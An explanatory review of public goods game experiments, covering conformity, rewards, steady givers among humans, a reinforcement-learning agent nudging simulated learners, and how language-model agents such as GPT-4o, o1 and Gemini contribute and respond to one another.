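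*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* considers whether a tendency to conform could evolve in games like these. In its simulations, conformity was unlikely to evolve from nothing in a social dilemma. It could evolve along with cooperation if people already had a general tendency to copy common behavior and groups competed with one another. But when the researchers took the cooperative groups out of this competition and had them play 40 more rounds, cooperation was not inherently stable. Common behavior can change from round to round, and players who only conform will follow it whether contributions rise or fall.

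## Can one player, human or artificial, raise the average and keep it high?

Players who follow the group will follow it upward as readily as downward, so one member who always gives everything might raise the others' contributions. Suppose three perfect matchers start at 8 tokens and a fourth player gives 20 in every round. In round two, each matcher gives 12, the average of what the other three players gave in round one. The matchers then give 14.7 in round three, 16.4 in round four, and 19.7 by round ten.

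Most people don't fully match what others give, though. If the other three players follow the average table from Zurich instead, their contributions settle at about 5.3 tokens each, compared with 1.7 in a group without a steady giver. The others then earn 29.1 tokens each per round, while the steady giver earns 14.3 and would earn at least 20 by keeping everything.

### A steady giver among people

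In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) recruited people online and put them in groups of three, with a computer program as the fourth player. For ten rounds, the program in each group either always gave its whole endowment, always matched the group's previous average or always gave nothing. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and the marginal per capita return was 0.375. Participants saw only the group's total and their own earnings. The experimenters told about half of the participants that the fourth player was an AI and the rest that it was human.

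The 236 people in the final sample gave 40 to 50 tokens at the start and 30 to 40 at the end, whichever rule the program followed. Groups with the steady giver gave slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Groups with the free-riding program gave a little more than those with the matching program, so the small differences look mostly like chance.

The effect may have been too small to detect. Mutzner and colleagues estimated that people gave 0.14 tokens more for each extra token in the others' previous average, and 0.28 more for each extra token they had given before. A program that gives 100 instead of 0 raises the average that each person faces by 33 tokens. On these estimates, that adds about 5 tokens to the person's next contribution, and about 7 once people have also responded to one another. A difference of 7 tokens is hard to detect with about 26 groups for each rule.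 The regression also compares the three rules while holding the others' previous average fixed, even though a steady giver changes that average.

The AI label mattered even less. People who thought the fourth player was an AI gave 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. Participants couldn't see what any single member had given, and Mutzner and colleagues think labels may matter more when they can.

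This is also a poor test of leadership, because players see only the total and so can't follow the giver's example. *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?* is better suited to that question. Fixed groups of four play 32 rounds with no leader, with a randomly chosen leader, or with a leader and the possibility of punishment or reward, which separates the effect of the example from that of the incentives.

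### Rewards for generous players

A steady giver earns less than everyone else in the group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous rewards promote cooperation*, nearly removed this disadvantage by letting players reward one another from a common fund. Sixty-four students in Beijing played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four with the standard payoffs. In ten of them, the experimenters put 20 percent of each player's earnings into the fund. Each player then divided 30 points among the other three, and each received a share of the fund in proportion to the points they were given. If everyone gave 10 tokens, for example, each earned 26, the fund held 20.8 tokens and a point was worth about 0.17.

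Half of the groups played the standard game first, and the other half started with the reward game.

| Version of the game | Average contribution, first five rounds | Average contribution, last five rounds | Trend per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, played first | 10.91 | 7.59 | −0.54 |
| Reward, played second | 14.68 | 14.11 | +0.18 |
| Reward, played first | 9.97 | 11.46 | +0.24 |
| Standard, played second | 9.14 | 4.03 | −1.03 |

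The trends leave out each version's last round, when contributions often drop. The trends were positive with rewards, though the +0.18 trend was not quite statistically significant.

Earlier experiments with rewards had been less successful. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* describes one in which rewards raised cooperation only temporarily and another in which they worked only when a reward was worth more to the receiver than it cost the giver. When players pay for rewards themselves, they can save money by rewarding nobody. In Beijing, players had already paid the tax and decided only who received the money.

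The students gave about 15 points to the most generous of the other three members, 10 to the second and 5 to the least generous. In the standard game, someone who gives one token more than the others earns one token less than they do. The tax reduced this gap to 0.8 tokens, and the rewards made up about 0.7 tokens of it, so generous players earned almost as much as the rest of their group.

Yang and colleagues explain the higher contributions with a rule in which players compare earnings:

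next contribution = a × own contribution + b × (own earnings − others' average earnings)

In the standard game, with *a* close to 1, this is the same as moving toward the previous average, because each extra token a player gives puts them one token behind. With rewards, generous players no longer fall behind, so they don't cut back. The rule uses earnings but is quite unlike payoff-based learning. It describes people who dislike earning more than others as well as earning less, so a free rider who earned more gives more in the next round.

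Yang and colleagues also see a few leaders among their 64 students. They classed eight as cooperators and estimated a = 1.03 for them, so these students would raise their contributions by 3 percent per round if everybody earned the same. But the confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 1.10, so they may only have kept their contributions steady.

Rewards also give selfish players a reason to contribute. The paper proves that selfish players could sustain contributions of up to 11.1 tokens in a single round if others rewarded them suitably. The students gave 14.4 tokens on average when they played the reward game second.

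Contributions didn't stay high once the rewards ended. Groups that had started with rewards gave an average of 4.0 tokens in their last five rounds, compared with 7.6 in groups that had never had them. The fall took some time, as expected if beliefs change slowly. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, also found that temporary rewards and sanctions raised contributions both while they were in place and after they ended. Monetary sanctions had the largest effect while in place, but the effect of rewards lasted longer.

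### A trained agent among simulated learners

Another way to raise contributions is to change what people see, as in the pandemic experiments, or whom they interact with. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* describes an artificial planner that McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained to break connections between players in a network or recommend new ones. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward.

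The standard game has no connections between players to change, so an agent can influence the others only through its contributions. In *Learning Nudges*, Shatayu Kulkarni and Sabine Brunswicker trained an agent to do this in 25-round games with three aspiration learners like those of Ezaki and colleagues. Each learner has an endowment of 1 per round, an aspiration level of 1, a threshold of 0.4 between low and high contributions, and β = 0.4.

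They trained two versions of the agent. One gets a reward equal to the three learners' total contribution in each round, and the other gets a reward proportional to the number of learners who give more than half. After training, each version played 10,000 games, which the table compares with 10,000 games among four learners.

| | Four learners | Agent rewarded for the total | Agent rewarded for high contributions |
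|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total contribution per game | 37.0 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Share of contributions above one half | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The totals fit three learners over 25 rounds, with a maximum of 75, so a learner's average contribution rose from about 0.49 to about 0.54 of its endowment. With an endowment of 20 tokens, that would be less than one extra token per round. The differences from the baseline are highly significant, but with 10,000 games in each condition almost any difference would be. The two versions of the agent did not differ significantly from each other.

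Both versions of the agent gave much more than a learner would for about seven rounds and then cut back. The learners' contributions started to rise around round ten. In individual games, learners tended to drift toward either high or low contributions, and the agents made drift toward high contributions more common.

### A subsidy or a norm?

Kulkarni and Brunswicker say that the agent's early contributions establish a social norm, which the learners then maintain on their own. But these learners respond only to their own payoffs, and each unit the agent contributes raises each learner's payoff by 0.4.

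If the agent gives its whole endowment instead of nothing, the stimulus in each learner's equations rises by about 0.16, which strengthens whatever a satisfied learner is already doing. A satisfied learner who intended to give 0.7 and did so then raises its intention by about 0.05 more than it otherwise would, while one who intended to give 0.2 and did so lowers its intention by about 0.03 more.

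This may explain why the agents give more early and cut back later. First contributions are random between 0 and 1, so about 60 percent of learners start above the threshold, and early giving by the agent helps more than it hurts. Later, in a group that has drifted toward low contributions, more giving by the agent would reinforce those low contributions. Without such an effect, it is hard to see why the agents cut back at all, because their rewards don't depend on what they give or earn.

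A simple experiment could test whether the agent acts as a subsidy or sets a norm. Researchers would remove the agent and add the same amounts directly to the players' payoffs. The simulated learners would behave exactly as before, but people who follow the others' contributions would not, since they would have no generous player to follow.

No people took part in the study, and all the learners were alike, with no free riders. The baseline also lacks the decline in contributions that the agent is supposed to counter. Learners start at 0.5 on average and give 0.49 over the whole game, while contributions in human groups usually fall well below their starting level in ten rounds. Kulkarni and Brunswicker did not include a program that always gives everything, so we can't tell whether the trained agent does better than that.

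A selfish player wouldn't copy the agent. The learners contribute 3 extra units over the game, which return about 1.2 units to the agent, enough to offset 2 extra units of its own contributions. But the agent contributes 3.5 extra units by giving everything for seven rounds instead of the half that a learner gives on average. The group as a whole still gains, so an operator who cares about the group might accept the loss.

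The paper's printed equations also have a problem, because they swap two factors from the 2016 model for learners who have just given little. After a satisfactory payoff, the intended contribution p should fall to p − p × s, where s is the stimulus, but the paper has p − (1 − p) × s. If p is 0.1 and s is 0.3, the original rule gives 0.07 and the printed one gives −0.17, which is not a possible contribution. Under the printed rule, learners who give little would respond to a generous agent by cutting their contributions much more than under the original rule. Kulkarni and Brunswicker share their code only on request, so it is unclear whether the simulations contain the same swap.

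### Do language models follow the average?

Unlike these learners, language models can read the rules and the other players' past contributions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested models that anyone can download, with four copies of the same model playing together for ten rounds with the standard payoffs. In round one, eight of the eleven models with complete results gave within 10 percentage points of half their endowment, much like people. In round ten, none was close to the 15 percent that Bin Tareaf takes as the human level. Seven models gave more at the end than at the start, three gave the same and one gave less. The contributions of a coded conditional cooperator in the same environment fell from 48 percent to 7 percent.

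Contributions by Gemma 2 agents rose from 50 percent to 99 percent. If they had exactly matched the previous average, contributions would have stayed at 50 percent. The agents must therefore have kept giving more than the others had given before, for some reason other than conformity.

Trends in cooperation also depend on the prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compares three language models over ten rounds with instructions in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation was higher when the pool's multiplier was higher. It often fell more steeply in Vietnamese than in English, although the payoffs were the same.

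These group averages don't show whether the agents respond to one another. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this by varying what the agents could see. Ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B played 20 rounds of six different games, including a public goods game. By default, each agent saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result. They added between 0 and 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions. In the public goods game, agents moved toward what the peers they could see had done.

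The public goods groups did best with no links. Ilami and Heydari conclude that imitation spreads whatever behavior is common, and that here it spread free riding. But their simplified equation doesn't produce this result. In it, agents move partly toward the average of the peers they see and partly toward a fixed target. If everyone sees everyone, the moves toward one another cancel out, and the group's average changes just as it would with no links. Since the group's earnings depend only on that average, they should be the same in both cases. One possible explanation is that the agents copy low contributors more readily than high ones, much as the people in Ashley and colleagues' reanalysis adjusted downward but not upward.

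### Steady givers among language models

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of ten players. Zero, one or two were programs that always gave everything, and the rest were language-model agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Players kept their earnings from round to round and chose what share of their wealth to contribute. The marginal per capita return was 0.3.

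Without a steady giver, the share that agents contributed started at about 55 percent and fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One steady giver canceled nearly all of this decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point per round. The effect was much clearer than the one Mutzner and colleagues found among people, even though each program made up a smaller part of its group.

Agents also predicted what the others would give. In groups with two steady givers, they underestimated the others' contributions by about 5 points more than agents in the baseline groups did. They also gave about 4 points less relative to their own predictions, which Hu and colleagues interpret as strategic free riding on the generous programs.

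Ordinary imperfect matching would produce the same pattern. A player who gives half of what they expect from others falls 2 tokens short when expecting 4 and 6 tokens short when expecting 12, so the gap grows as the expected contribution rises, even though the player's rule hasn't changed. Agents that update their beliefs slowly would also underestimate what others will give when the group's contributions are rising.

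After ten rounds, Hu and colleagues moved the agents to a one-round game with strangers. The agents' contributions there did not depend significantly on whether their earlier group had contained steady givers. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents had not adopted a norm of cooperation. We should also expect this result from agents that follow the average, since the new group had no past contributions to follow.

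In some groups, agents saw each member's contribution instead of only the average. This slowed the decline by about 3 points per round, as much as one steady giver did. The result seems to conflict with Ilami and Heydari's finding that seeing peers is harmful, but the models and games differed. Hu and colleagues ran only three games for each combination of conditions, so the estimates for individual combinations are uncertain.

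### Reasoning models pull the average down

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, usually give less than other models. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave models a one-round game in which they could contribute everything or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and its reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time, but its reasoning version only twice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed much less, contributing 99 times without extended reasoning and 93 times with it.

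Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, with 100 games for every possible mix of the two models. They didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be. In unmixed groups, GPT-4o agents cooperated almost all the time and o1 agents about 20 percent of the time. In mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on and o1 cooperated more. Regression to the mean can't explain these changes, because the models stayed near their starting levels in the unmixed groups.

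The two models influenced each other unequally. Groups with two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents started at 57.5 percent cooperation and ended below 50 percent. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Average earnings after ten rounds were 3,932 points in groups with only GPT-4o and 740 in groups with only o1.

A model can also consider others' past contributions without following them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. The four traditional models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 of 20 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini had the lowest average, and its groups eventually stopped contributing.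 In one round, its output mentioned that others had given about 10 tokens and concluded that giving nothing would maximize its own payoff. A conditional cooperator with the same information would have given close to 10.

More reasoning did not always reduce giving in this experiment. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that at the low and medium settings, it mostly kept its contribution fixed whatever the others did.

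Other models also fail to adjust their contributions when conditions change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests language models in a collective-risk game, where a group that contributes too little may lose its money. Every model contributed something even when its partners were scripted so that any contribution would lose money, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Such a model might be a reliable contributor, but free riders could exploit it indefinitely.

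If a language model like this joined three people who saw only the group's total, it would have the same role as Mutzner and colleagues' program and probably as small an effect. A model that responds to the group, as GPT-4o did when it played with o1, might stop contributing.
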